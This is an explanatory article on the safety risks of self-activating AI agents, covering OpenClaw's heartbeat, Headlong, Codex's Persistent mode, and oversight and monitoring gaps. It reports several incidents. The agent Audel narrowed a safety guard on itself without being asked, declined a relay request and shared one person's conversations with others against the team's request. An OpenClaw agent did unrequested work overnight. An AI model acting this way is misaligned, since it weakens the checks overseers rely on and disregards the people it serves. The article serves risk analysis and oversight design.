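# How risks differ between AI that acts only when prompted and agents that activate themselves

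## Prompted, scheduled and self-starting agents

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly, with tools that let it change things outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, editing a file or buying a train ticket. Until about 2026, most users typed a task, and the agent worked on it and then stopped. Many newer agents also start work without being asked, when a timer goes off, a message arrives, or the agent reaches a wake-up time it set for itself earlier.

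Companies sell some agents as "always-on" or "proactive", but each word covers several designs, so this section uses two narrower terms. A *prompt-triggered system* runs only when a person or program sends it a request, and stops when it has answered. A *self-activating agent* can run without a new human request, started by a timer, an event or its own earlier decision.

### From model to agent

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a mailbox, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents, describes the usual agent as a model, a set of tools, and an execution loop that chooses and invokes tools based on the model's output. The *harness* is the software that supplies the tools, runs the loop and stores the files.

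Suppose a woman asks an agent why her internet bill has gone up. The harness sends the model her question and descriptions of the tools. The model returns a line of structured text that amounts to "search the mailbox for bills from this provider". The harness performs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model then requests two of the bills, so the harness fetches them and makes another call. Eventually the model answers that a discount ran out in March, and the loop ends because this output contains no tool request.

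Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, defines terms for the parts of this work. A *run* is one cycle in which an event reaches the agent, and the agent does the task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. A *session* is the transcript of messages and tool calls that the model sees while it works. Several runs may share one session, in which case the model still sees in the afternoon what the agent read in the morning.

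A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session's transcript nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. This process, called *compaction*, loses detail. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting state, warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on a general test of recall.

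*Persistent memory* consists of files or records that outlast a session and that the harness reads into later ones. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Its long-term memory consists of ordinary text files, one for curated knowledge and others for daily notes and task tracking. At the start of a session, the harness loads the curated notes into the model's instructions, along with files that describe the agent's persona and its owner's circumstances. The agent can edit all of these files with its usual file tools, so it can change the instructions it will receive in later sessions.

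### Five ways a run can begin

The internet bill can serve as the example for all five. The industry uses this example too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement about the company's personal agents, lists catching an unexpected increase in the bill among the things a "dot" will do for its owner.

1. A human request. The woman notices the higher bill and asks about it. The agent looks into the matter and answers, and nothing more happens until she writes again.
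2. A schedule or event with a fixed task. She has set up a rule: on the first of the month, or whenever a bill arrives by email, compare it with the last one and report any increase. A task that a computer starts at set times is a *cron job*. Programmers have used them since the 1970s, and the only new part is that a language model does the comparing.
3. A timer, after which the agent picks the task. Every half hour the harness wakes the agent with a general instruction to see whether anything needs doing. Usually nothing does. One morning the agent finds the new bill among the unread mail and starts looking for a better deal. OpenClaw's *heartbeat*, a timer that wakes the agent, belongs here.
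4. A waking time and task that the agent sets. Having written to the provider to ask for the old discount, the agent makes an entry in its own schedule: wake on Thursday, look for a reply, and draft a complaint if there is none. Nobody told it to come back on Thursday. This is *self-scheduling*.
5. A loop that never pauses. Nothing has to wake this agent, because it does not sleep. When it has dealt with the bill it goes straight on to rival tariffs, then to the electricity contract, and so on until someone stops it or the money for model calls runs out.

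Everything on the list except the human request counts as self-activation, but cron jobs and heartbeats both depend on a timer that a human chose. An agent with a heartbeat has some freedom over what it does when it wakes. Unless it also has a tool for editing the timer, it can't choose when it wakes, and the person who set the interval knows when the next run is due. Only self-scheduling and the unbroken loop are activation from within, where the agent's own activity triggers its next stretch of work, though a person still had to start the agent initially.

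Product descriptions blur the line between scheduled and self-starting agents. *Right on Schedule*, a release note for the coding agent Amp, says that Amp's agents can now set their own schedules and wake themselves up with all their context and history. But its sample requests include "remind me on Slack in two days" and an order to check on a job every ten minutes. In these cases the human picks the timing and the agent only enters it, much like setting up a cron job on request. The same tool would presumably let an agent choose the time itself, and Headlong and Codex, agents that set their own next task, go further in that direction. Whether a given run is scheduled or self-started depends on who chose when it would happen.

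A model may be unable to tell whether a person started a run. Zhang and colleagues note that a heartbeat run reaches the model as what is effectively another user message, so every run the model receives has a prompt. The runs differ in whether a human wrote that prompt and whether anyone is waiting for the answer.

### From AutoGPT to Muse

Agents that run in a continuous loop drew wide attention before more restrained designs did. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, two small open-source projects had the model manage its own to-do list. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, took a role and a few goals from the user and had the model plan and carry out steps towards them. It asked for approval before each command unless the user switched on "continuous mode". BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a short script that looped through three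 model calls. The first carried out the top task on a list, the second wrote new tasks based on the result, and the third reordered the list. Both projects became famous quickly but were much slower to become useful, because the models of the time lost track of the task or repeated themselves.

The large companies' products again acted only on request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent with its own computer that would brief users on client meetings or buy the ingredients for a breakfast when asked. The announcement uses the word "proactively" to describe how the agent chooses tools within a task the user has set. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the product team, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user", but that in future the agent should also do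 things the user had not asked for.

On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Three weeks later OpenAI released Dots, which *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "always-on agents". Fried's report from the launch, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026), says the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries on what it may do alone. The dot then keeps working in the background on its own cloud computer and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. At first, only business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could have one. OpenAI extended Dots to people who pay $20 a month on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Depending on which accounts its user connects, a dot may be able to send email and make purchases.

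Muse is the only one of these agents with published usage figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

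These figures count people, so they are a poor measure of how much Muse does unprompted. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data, seen by its reporters, from some weeks after the launch. More than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. So perhaps a million people used the agent in a week when they didn't prompt it. But "in some way" could mean only opening the app, so this is weak evidence for self-activation at scale.

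### Four things to compare

*Oversight* is a person's ability to know what an agent is doing, and to approve, correct or forbid it in time to make a difference. In OpenAI's example, a dot finds that a television its owner bought is now on sale for less. It checks the shop's price-match policy unasked, but starts the refund request only after the owner approves. How well this approval step works as oversight depends on how attentive the owner is.

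In *monitoring*, people or software watch and record runs to catch bad ones. *AutoSpec* treats the record of a session as an execution trace $\tau = \langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$, in which each event $e_i$ holds a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the state, an action and a tool output. The trace counts as unsafe if the agent's actions violated a safety property. A self-activating agent can leave as full a trace as a prompted one, but for many of its runs nobody has a reason to look at the trace.

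*Interruptibility* is how reliably a person can halt an agent, including runs it has yet to start. Halting future runs hardly matters for a system that acts only when prompted. It matters a good deal for an agent scheduled to run again on Thursday, because stopping today's run doesn't cancel the next one.

An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it. *Drift* is a gradual change in the agent's behaviour away from what the operator set, without the operator deciding to change it. For example, an agent might begin by reporting increases in the internet bill and, after months of writing notes to itself, end up cancelling contracts.

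The differences between a chatbot and OpenClaw on these four counts may not all come from the trigger. Self-activating agents also tend to have long runs, stored memory, broad permissions and an absent operator, none of which requires a timer. A coding agent can work for a day on a single request, and a chat assistant that never starts anything can remember its user for years. Conversely, a nightly cron job may run a model for ten seconds with no memory and read-only access. Much of the available evidence comes from agents that combined self-activation with all of these features, so it is hard to tell what the trigger contributed.

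### Where the break lies

Three publications from 2026 locate the important change in different places.

Ding and colleagues, writing in June, locate the difference in stored state. They argue that an ordinary agent resets after each task, so a safety argument has to cover only one episode. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, the agent is well behaved. That argument fails, they say, once the agent keeps information between tasks. They call an agent always-on if its actions depend on things it stored earlier as well as on the current prompt or task. Such an agent needs an identity that survives restarts, durable state that it owns and can change, and a way to use that state in later actions. It does not have to run continuously, so an agent that wakes once a day with yesterday's notes qualifies, while one that runs nonstop but erases everything between requests does not.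 A chatbot with saved memories also qualifies even though it acts only when prompted, so their category does not match the division between prompted and self-activating systems.

By state they mean more than memories. Permissions, login credentials, open commitments and the conditions that trigger a run all count, because any of them can authorise a later action. They put six questions to every stored item. Suppose the agent with the internet bill holds a note that its owner is happy to switch provider if it saves money:

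- Authority: who or what permits this note to influence an action, and does the permission still hold?
- Scope: for which user, task, tool or period may the agent use it? Does it cover the electricity contract?
- Mutability: can the owner revise the note, and does it ever lapse?
- Provenance: where did it come from? She may have said it, or the agent may have inferred it from a provider's advertisement.
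- Recoverability: if the note turns out to be wrong, can anyone find and reverse the switches it led to?
- Actionability: is it a piece of evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill, or a standing commitment to act?

The last answer determines how strict the others must be. A mistaken preference does limited damage, but a mistaken commitment leads the agent to act on the world, so commitments need firmer authority and a better way to undo them. Ding and colleagues think the field has neglected these safeguards. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 dealt with retrieving state and only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions based on it. They searched especially hard for work on governance, so gaps in their search probably don't explain the shortage, though they call the counts estimates, not a census. They accept that builders can skip rollback where state is short-lived, but not the broader defence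 that most agent state is disposable and a wrong entry is easy to overwrite. When an agent keeps state and takes consequential actions based on it, they say, somebody should have to defend the choice to leave out the safeguards.

Anthropic's November guide is much less dramatic. It says "always-on" describes the user's experience, while the agent "spends most of its time asleep" and runs on the same core loop as other agents. The difference is in the surrounding architecture, which controls when the agent wakes, what carries over between runs and how the work reaches the user. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, gives a similar account. It says an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently", so if 10,000 agents are each active one per cent of the time, about 100 are running at any moment. Both companies have a platform to sell, and neither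 text is a risk assessment. But if the loop is the same, much of what people have learned about the safety of prompted agents should carry over, and the new risks should come from parts that a developer can inspect and set.

A March paper by Zhang and colleagues says in its subtitle that background running itself "inherently enables" the silent pollution of an agent's memory. During a heartbeat run, the agent reads mail, news feeds and posts that its user neither asked about nor saw. In OpenClaw, it did so by default in the same session as the user's own conversation. In the paper's example, an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of some software. The user never opens the email, but days later asks the agent to deploy that software, and the agent picks the recommended version. An ordinary false claim is enough to cause this, even without prompt injection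 (text that the agent takes for an instruction). After a background run, the agent can repeat the claim as if it were its own knowledge, whereas a search requested by the user would probably have returned the claim with a reference, and the user could have rejected it.

The three positions are closer than their wording suggests. The route that Zhang and colleagues describe passes through a shared session and often a memory file. Ding and colleagues would call that state without provenance, and a developer who shares Anthropic's view could call it a poor choice of session. Ding and colleagues also grant that timing matters. They say that for a scheduled or continuously running agent, the question is when it is appropriate to act on stored state at all, while for an agent that a user wakes, the question is whether state from last time still authorises the action. Tests of what agents absorb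 during background runs bear on this, but the cleanest test would change only the trigger. The model, memory, permissions and reading material would stay the same, with a person prompting the agent in one arm and a timer starting it in the other. If the harm were equal, stored state would be the better explanation. If it were worse under the timer, background running would itself be adding to the harm, most likely because no one is waiting to check the result.

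## OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it had become Clawdbot, then Moltbot for a few days, and finally OpenClaw at the end of that month. Two well-known incidents, the deletion of Summer Yue's emails and the affair of the MJ Rathbun agent, involved OpenClaw agents. Because its code and documentation are public, outsiders can check exactly how it wakes an agent, which they can't do with Muse or Dots.

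The Gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background, wakes the agent. It queues messages, timer signals and other events, and allows only one run at a time in each session. According to *OpenClaw Architecture*, in the newsletter theagentstack, when an assistant seems to have had an idea at three in the morning, usually a timer or other event put an item in the queue and the agent took an ordinary turn.

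### One heartbeat from start to finish

Suppose the woman with the internet bill runs OpenClaw with the default settings of spring 2026. She keeps a short checklist called HEARTBEAT.md in the agent's workspace, the folder that holds its files. The timer fires half an hour after the last heartbeat, or an hour after it for people who sign in to Anthropic's models in certain ways. The Gateway first makes its own checks, postponing the run if the agent is busy and skipping it if the time falls outside any active hours she has set or if the checklist is effectively empty.

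Next, the Gateway sends the model a fixed text in place of a user's message. In OpenClaw's documentation as of April 2026, this text instructs the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, to follow it strictly, and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the agent is to reply HEARTBEAT_OK. The first of three lines in the documentation's sample checklist is "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?" So the agent opens the mailbox and finds the new bill. A heartbeat is a full agent turn with tools, so the agent could also write to the provider.

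If the agent's final reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, the Gateway removes that marker and discards the rest if it is no longer than 300 characters. A reply such as "Bill up by nine pounds, wrote to the provider. HEARTBEAT_OK" would never reach her. The Gateway treats anything else as an alert and sends it to the chat named in the settings. In January, the default was the last contact, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). By April, the default was no outside destination, so the heartbeat still ran, but the harness sent no alerts to her messaging apps until she chose a destination.

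### A task file that the agent can rewrite

HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary text file that the agent can edit. OpenClaw's documentation from July suggests asking the agent in chat to add a daily calendar check or shorten the checklist. Owners can also add a line to the heartbeat prompt that lets the agent replace a stale checklist with a better one without being asked.

The woman knows when the next run is due, but she knows what the agent will do then only if she has read the file since the agent last changed it. The file could also hold a block of tasks with separate intervals, such as checking the inbox every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. An agent can take a small step towards scheduling itself, without any special tool, by editing those intervals. This changes when each task comes up, though the agent still can't wake more often than the timer allows.

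Still, the checklist is a plain file that is easier to inspect than most other parts of an agent. It is short, written in everyday language and kept in a known place, so an owner who can't program can see what the agent will look for and delete any line she dislikes. This helps only if she opens the file now and then, and the harness does nothing to ensure that she does.

### One session for the owner and the timer

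Heartbeats share the owner's session by default so that the agent can use what she has already told it. If she mentioned at breakfast that money is tight this month, the agent that finds the bill at noon can see that remark and judge that the increase is worth a message.

The arrangement is expensive because the model has to reread the whole conversation at every heartbeat. In March the programmer George Zhang added an option, still off by default, that gives each heartbeat a fresh session (*Heartbeat*, 2026). According to his description, this cuts token use by about 95 per cent or more, from around 100,000 tokens per run to between 2,000 and 5,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). At 48 runs a day, daily use falls from around 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000. Zhang mentions only cost, but the option also separates what the agent reads in the background from what its owner says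 to it.

Sharing also brings what the agent reads in the background into the owner's conversation. Zhang and colleagues described this route to silent pollution and then tested it experimentally.

### Hidden steps and the fix of February 2026

OpenClaw's web chat hides the heartbeat prompts, the quiet acknowledgements and the tool calls in between, so the owner does not see a heartbeat that ends without an alert. Showing them all would produce forty-eight messages a day reporting that nothing had happened, which would lead owners to mute the agent and miss an alert that mattered, such as one about a bill. The session transcript on disk did keep the hidden steps, at least at first, so an operator could use it to reconstruct a quiet run.

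On 16 February 2026, OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* proposed a change to this. With the change, the harness records the size of the transcript file before each heartbeat. If the agent replies HEARTBEAT_OK, sends nothing or repeats an earlier alert, the harness cuts the file back to that size. If the agent raises a new alert, the harness leaves the file as it is. The source code for version 2026.3.22 includes a test for this behaviour, so the fix had probably shipped by late March.

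The stated aim of pruning was to stop "zero-information exchanges" from filling up the model's context. Pruning also partly addresses the concern raised by Zhang and colleagues, since text from a pruned run is no longer there to influence the next conversation. They consider it insufficient because background material still passes through the session the owner uses. Runs that end in an alert stay in the transcript, along with everything the agent read during the run.

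The fix makes monitoring harder. Cutting the transcript back removes everything the run added to it, and the agent itself decides whether that happens. Suppose the agent reads forty emails, adds a line to its long-term memory based on one of them, and replies HEARTBEAT_OK. The line stays in memory, but the transcript no longer shows where it came from, so an operator would need another log to find out. According to the current documentation, the transcript "can still contain" quiet heartbeats for audit, which leaves it unclear how many it does contain.

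### Cron jobs and incoming events

The woman could instead have a cron job check the bill, starting at an exact time without any heartbeat. The Gateway stores these jobs on disk, so a restart doesn't lose them. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, a job can run in its own session or join the main session, where it waits for the next heartbeat.

The two mechanisms also differ in the records they leave. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a guide to choosing between them, describes task records as "always created" for scheduled jobs and "never created" for heartbeats. An operator can list these records with one command and audit them with another. The heartbeat therefore leaves less for a person to check, even though it gives the agent more freedom over what to do.

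Incoming events are a third way to start the agent. Another program can send the Gateway a web request, or Gmail can notify it of new mail, and the agent then starts within moments or at the next heartbeat, depending on the settings. With email, the sender picks the time instead of the owner or the agent, and the number of runs depends on how much mail arrives. A mail watcher that OpenClaw added in August is off by default for all incoming messages, and once switched on it accepts only authenticated mail from listed senders. It hands each message to a restricted agent that cannot send or alter mail. Strangers cannot control when the heartbeat runs, but the agent can still read their emails in the inbox.

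The heartbeat can cover a broader range of information than both. The guide recommends it for inboxes, calendars and notifications, where approximate timing is good enough and one run can cover several checks. A job that only compares bills won't detect that the provider has announced an outage on the morning of the woman's online job interview. An agent that checks the mail and calendar together might, and it could warn her while she is still travelling. Someone would have to think of that combination in advance to write a cron job for it.

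### Forty-eight runs a day

With a 30-minute interval, the agent runs 48 times a day, nearly five times as often as an assistant that its user prompts ten times a day. The difference in how much attention the user pays is even larger. Someone who asks a question is normally waiting for the answer and can see if it is bad before asking the next one. If the user sleeps eight hours, 16 of the 48 heartbeats happen during that time.

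If an operator reads the log once a day, just after a run has finished, the newest run is a few minutes old and the oldest is 23.5 hours old, so a run waits almost 12 hours on average to be read. If a random run goes wrong, between 0 and 47 more runs follow before the operator finds out, 23.5 on average. In a shared session, or with an edited task file, each of those runs may build on the mistake. At one minute per run, reading the log takes 48 minutes a day, or 5.6 hours a week. An operator who can spare only ten minutes a day has 12.5 seconds for each run.

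The actual number of runs is often lower. With active hours from nine in the morning to ten at night, the timer gives 26 runs a day, and the Gateway skips some of those. ClawDocs' *Heartbeat System*, an unofficial guide, says most cycles end in HEARTBEAT_OK, which would mean that most of the remaining runs do very little. The guide offers no data, but the claim is plausible for a short checklist. The number of runs measures how many separate times the agent acts before anyone looks, but it is a poor measure of activity, since one long coding job that a person requested can change more files than a week of heartbeats.

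### An almost empty file at 2:47 in the morning

Suzuki Shoten's blog post *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* relies solely on the account of a practitioner who used OpenClaw on a client project. On 29 March 2026, from 2:47 to 5:24 in the morning, the agent did work that nobody had asked for. It made 19 tool calls, including seven that ran commands, such as checking the weather and the state of a code repository, six that read files about its persona, its owner and its past, and three that changed or created files as it tidied its own memory. This cost $1.29, about 43 times what the author expected to pay in a day.

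The agent seems to have looked for work because its general instructions, in AGENTS.md, were to find tasks proactively and not just return HEARTBEAT_OK. The author instead blames HEARTBEAT.md, a configuration file containing only a template comment, which a person would take to mean "do nothing" but the agent took as permission to choose its own work. The shared session explains more of the cost than the feedback loop the author also describes, because the model processed about 103,000 tokens for each of the 23 messages. The loop came from a rule that the agent must check its status after every reply, but only two of the 19 calls were status checks, so it can't explain much.

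OpenClaw was supposed to skip heartbeats when the checklist was empty. In the April documentation, a file counted as empty only if it held nothing but blank lines and headings, so a comment probably let the heartbeat run. By July, a file could also contain comments and still count as empty. If the file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and "the model decides what ...", so an owner who deletes the checklist gives the agent more freedom than one who empties it.

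The same instructions could also have sent a prompted agent off course, but the person prompting it would probably have noticed the odd reply and stopped. Here, the timer started the agent while everyone was asleep. The damage was trivial. Suzuki Shoten fixed the problem by making HEARTBEAT_OK the file's only instruction, deleting the orders to be proactive, and moving the heartbeat to a fresh session with a small model on the author's own machine. In the post, Suzuki Shoten also complains that OpenClaw had no way to detect abnormal token use by an agent, so the only protection was a spending cap with the model provider.

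### What changed in August

OpenClaw rebuilt the heartbeat in a version released on 30 August. According to the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, the harness no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running, and owners of existing installations have to run a repair command to carry their tasks over. An owner who skipped that step would still see a checklist in the old file, but it would no longer have any effect.

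Its replacement is a "monitor scratch", a note of up to 256 kilobytes in a database. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Heartbeat*, the agent can replace the whole note at the end of any heartbeat, and the owner has to run a command to see it. This weakens the argument based on the plain file. But the new default prompt is narrower and instructs the agent to put recurring work into scheduled jobs, each with its own history and off switch. The agent can create these jobs itself, so it has gained some control over timing, though the records have improved.

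Alerts now go to the owner by default, and if the harness can't find a way to reach the owner, it skips the routine check. This fixes the April default, under which an agent could work for weeks with no way to reach a person. To stay quiet, the agent now replies NO_REPLY. If it did something meaningful in a heartbeat but chose not to report it, the harness keeps a short note and gives it to the model at the owner's next message. The owner isn't told unless she asks.

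OpenClaw now stops a heartbeat run after ten minutes unless the operator sets a different limit, which might have shortened the March incident. However, a run that resumes after a background command can last up to 48 hours. OpenClaw also now switches off recurring jobs after ten failures in a row, but this wouldn't have helped Suzuki Shoten, whose agent was succeeding at work that nobody wanted.

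The interval, the shared session and the hidden acknowledgements have not changed. Setting the interval to zero turns off the timer, but a background command that finishes afterwards can still wake the agent for another turn.

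## Headlong and Codex, agents that set their own next task

OpenClaw's heartbeat runs at an interval its owner sets. Two designs that became public in the last week of August 2026 let the agent decide more. In Headlong, an open-source harness from the Laude Institute and MIT, each run schedules the next one and the model picks the subject. In "Persistent mode", an unreleased setting for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the model picks the follow-up task and when to return to it.

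### A loop that asks for the next thought

The launch post, Laude's *Headlong* (2026), boils the design down to an infinite loop that keeps prompting a language model to "choose the next thought given your past thoughts". A thought here is a piece of model output. It can be plain text, which only goes into the agent's record, or it can include a script in Bash, a command language common on Linux and Mac computers, which the harness runs immediately. One turn of the loop has five steps:

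1. A new entry in the agent's record wakes the loop.
2. The harness turns the record into a prompt, with recent entries word for word and older ones in ever shorter summaries.
3. The model answers. If the answer contains a script, the harness runs it, adds the output and calls the model again.
4. The run ends when an answer contains no script or the model marks it as final.
5. The run schedules its own next wake-up, which becomes a new entry in the record, and the loop starts over.

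A Headlong agent pauses between runs, although Laude describes it as "never asleep". While nobody writes to it, the pause doubles from 5 seconds to 10, then 20, up to a cap $C$ that the operator can set, so the $n$-th pause lasts $\min(5 \cdot 2^{n-1}, C)$ seconds. With a cap of five minutes, for example, an idle agent would start up to 288 runs a day, six times as many as OpenClaw's heartbeat. A new message removes the pause. In normal operation, the model therefore chooses its next task but not when to start it, because the formula sets the pause. But Laude built Headlong so that an agent can inspect and modify any part of itself, presumably including the formula.

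In this design, a message from a person is one more observation in the record, alongside script outputs and the agent's earlier thoughts, and doesn't start the work. The model chooses whether and when to reply, even to a message saying "stop", so someone who wants to be sure the agent stops has to use a control outside the model. According to the project's README file, *Headlong*, one command pauses a given agent, and another, which the file calls a panic button, kills every Headlong process on the machine.

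### Audel's first weeks

Laude named its agent Audel, and the whole team shares it through Slack, Telegram and a mobile app. Everything known about Audel comes from Laude, which chose the episodes for a launch post. Laude identified the code changes behind two of those episodes and printed 15 of the 343 log lines from one night. Outsiders can therefore check that the fixes exist, but not how typical they were.

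On its first day, Audel sent a team member an audit of that person's eight stale git branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Ten minutes later it wrote again to correct its count. Another time, without being asked, it reviewed two colleagues' unfinished branches and found a model name written directly into the code.

The longest episode concerns Audel's own memory. On 5 August it built a small background program to monitor its thoughts and retrieve related memories. The program worked in a direct test. Late that night, with nobody writing to it, Audel checked whether the program was properly connected and found that it had retrieved nothing for any thought so far, because it was looking in a place where thoughts were never stored. Audel rewrote the code, noticed that its first edit had silently failed, applied it again and tested the result. It did all this in 48 minutes without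 anyone's permission. The log for that stretch grew by about seven lines a minute, faster than a colleague could comfortably follow live.

Audel works in its own copy of Headlong's code, and Laude has merged more than 50 of Audel's changes into the main version, including this repair. A person can refuse a change at the merge, before it reaches other people's agents, but by then Audel was already running the repaired program.

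The second fix is more awkward because Audel rewrote a restriction on itself while nobody was talking to it. Audel had accidentally shut down its own service three times, and nothing had restarted it, so Laude added a guard that blocks such attempts. Two days later, during a test run that nobody had requested, Audel traced a hanging test to the guard, which was also preventing it from stopping other agents on the same machine. Audel narrowed the guard to cover only its own service, and Laude merged the change. By Laude's account the guard was too broad, but Audel has full access to its machine, so a bad rewrite could have gone through just as easily.

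Some of what Audel did was less helpful. When a colleague asked it to pass on a message, it declined, and a status line showed that it had read a follow-up message and chosen not to answer. It often tells one person what it has been doing with another, although the team has asked it not to. Laude now assumes that anything said to Audel is shared with everyone. It hasn't studied what happens when two people give Audel conflicting instructions.

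The leaks come from the single shared record, so a prompt-triggered assistant that kept all its users' conversations in one record could leak in the same way. The unprompted reviews and repairs are better evidence about self-activation, though Audel also had stored memory and broad permissions.

Audel's habits also changed. At first it handed many subtasks to copies of itself and merged 64 of their results in two days. But a safety timer killed any command that produced no output for 30 seconds, which ended most of the early experiments. Audel struggled with the timer for about 40 minutes, then mostly stopped using copies and merged only 12 results over the next twelve days. This was a small, harmless case of drift that Laude didn't choose, and Laude still hopes to see Audel use copies. Laude noticed the change because it could count merges. Laude has also adjusted how far Audel may modify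 itself and how eagerly Audel answers messages, but it judges those effects mostly by impression.

### Containers and spending caps

Laude calls Headlong "alpha research software" and advises users to run the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), keep sensitive secrets away from it, and give it a dedicated API key with a spending cap. An API key is the password that lets a program use a paid model.

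If the computer has Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, Headlong runs the agent's scripts inside one by default. The agent can then access only the files and credentials its operator provides. Without Docker, the installer requires explicit confirmation before continuing. According to the *Headlong* README, the isolation has a gap if the container connects to a model on the same computer, because the agent's code may be able to reach other services there.

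Laude runs the Audel agent directly on a dedicated virtual machine instead of in the container. Laude therefore considers the worst case to be the loss of that machine and the credentials on it, which are a model key and some chat tokens.

Background thinking costs Laude $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Suzuki Shoten's runaway heartbeat, which an OpenClaw user wrote up as an incident, cost about 49 cents an hour, so a Headlong agent's normal idling costs two to four times as much. The models differ, but the comparison shows that a malfunction in Audel would be hard to spot from the bill alone.

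At those rates, a $50 cap would stop the agent after 25 to 50 hours. Because the model provider enforces the cap, it works when nobody is watching and the agent can't edit it. But it applies regardless of what the agent is doing, so it would cut off a useful repair as readily as a harmful one.

### What Codex would do in Persistent mode

On 27 August, WIRED reported that Codex's code, much of which is public, contained an unreleased Persistent mode. According to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, an agent in this mode would work until its user puts it to sleep, and a related feature called "Proactivity" would have it create follow-up tasks for itself. Some users had complained that Codex shuts off before it finishes.

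*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, a close reading of the prompt template in the code, describes an agent that wakes, checks and goes back to sleep, so headlines about a sleepless agent are misleading. If the harness calls the model again without a new request, the template instructs it to look for useful follow-up work. Before each sleep, the agent records its goal, recent status, completion criteria and the time of the next check. It should wake every one to three minutes while work is moving and wait longer when progress slows. A timed waking is not in itself a reason to message the user.

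The article illustrates this with a hypothetical example. A user asks Codex to fix an unreliable software test. Codex fixes it, notes that it still has to confirm the fix in the project's automated checks, and schedules itself to wake in two minutes. When the checks fail, Codex reads the logs, attributes the failure to network trouble and postpones its next look. Once the checks pass, it reports to the user and asks whether to fix two similar weaknesses in the same file.

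The note that the agent leaves before sleeping helps oversight, because anyone who opens it can see what the agent is trying to do and when it will next wake. But the note goes out of date quickly, because an agent that wakes every one to three minutes starts 480 to 1,440 runs a day, and each can end with a new note.

When a user asks for ongoing monitoring, the template forbids the agent from ending the task on its own. This prevents it from quietly abandoning something the user relies on, but it also leaves the task with no natural end or limit on cost. The rule is in tension with OpenAI's own incident report, cited in the article, which lists persisting indefinitely on seemingly impossible tasks among four kinds of misaligned behaviour.

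*Fix the Code* distinguishes background agents by who controls the alarm that wakes them and who controls their task list. With Codex's existing Automations, a person controls both. In Persistent mode, the model would control both, a combination that the article says had never existed before. That claim is slightly too strong, because BabyAGI wrote its own task list in 2023, although it ran without pausing and so needed no alarm. Google's Gemini Managed Agents leave waking and the order of tasks to ordinary code, so the model only does the work it receives.

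### Whether Persistent mode has shipped

In August, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing persistent mode but had "no immediate plans to launch it", according to *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, an article for Codex users. The feature was then in early test builds of version 0.151.0, while the stable version was 0.150.1. The test builds showed the option in the menu, but it could not be used because OpenAI's servers still marked it as disabled. All the descriptions of its behaviour therefore come from reading the code rather than watching it run.

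By 18 November Codex had reached version 0.170.0. Persistent mode does not appear in OpenAI's release notes from 27 October onwards, as collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so it had probably not launched under that name. OpenAI launched Dots in September, but they are a separate product.

Codex has a more modest kind of self-activation. An update on 31 October let users choose "Resume" or "Keep paused" when they reopened the app after a quit or crash had interrupted a chat. From 10 November, the app resumed interrupted chats automatically if they had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same account. A person still sets the goal, but the app no longer waits for the user to decide whether to continue these chats. Someone who quits the app to halt a task may therefore find it running again the next morning.

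### Anthropic's five parts

Anthropic divides the architecture around an always-on agent into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Suppose the email with the internet bill arrives just as a scheduled check is due. Without the inbox, both events would call the agent directly, so two runs could start and each could write to the provider, and a crash could lose one of the events. With the inbox, every source adds its event to a durable list, usually a database table. A background worker takes events from the list, which records their status so the software can discard duplicates.

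Timers and memory serve much the same purposes as in OpenClaw. Permissions determine what the agent may do alone and what it must ask about. The outbox delivers the agent's work to the user.

Of the five, only permissions directly limit what a self-started run may do. The inbox and timers affect how often runs start and who can start one. If the developer connects no email events, a stranger can't start a run by emailing the agent. An outbox can hold a message for checking, but only if the agent has no other way to send it, such as a separate email tool. Memory doesn't restrict anything and can loosen a restriction. For example, the agent might rely on an old note that its owner is happy to switch provider instead of asking her.

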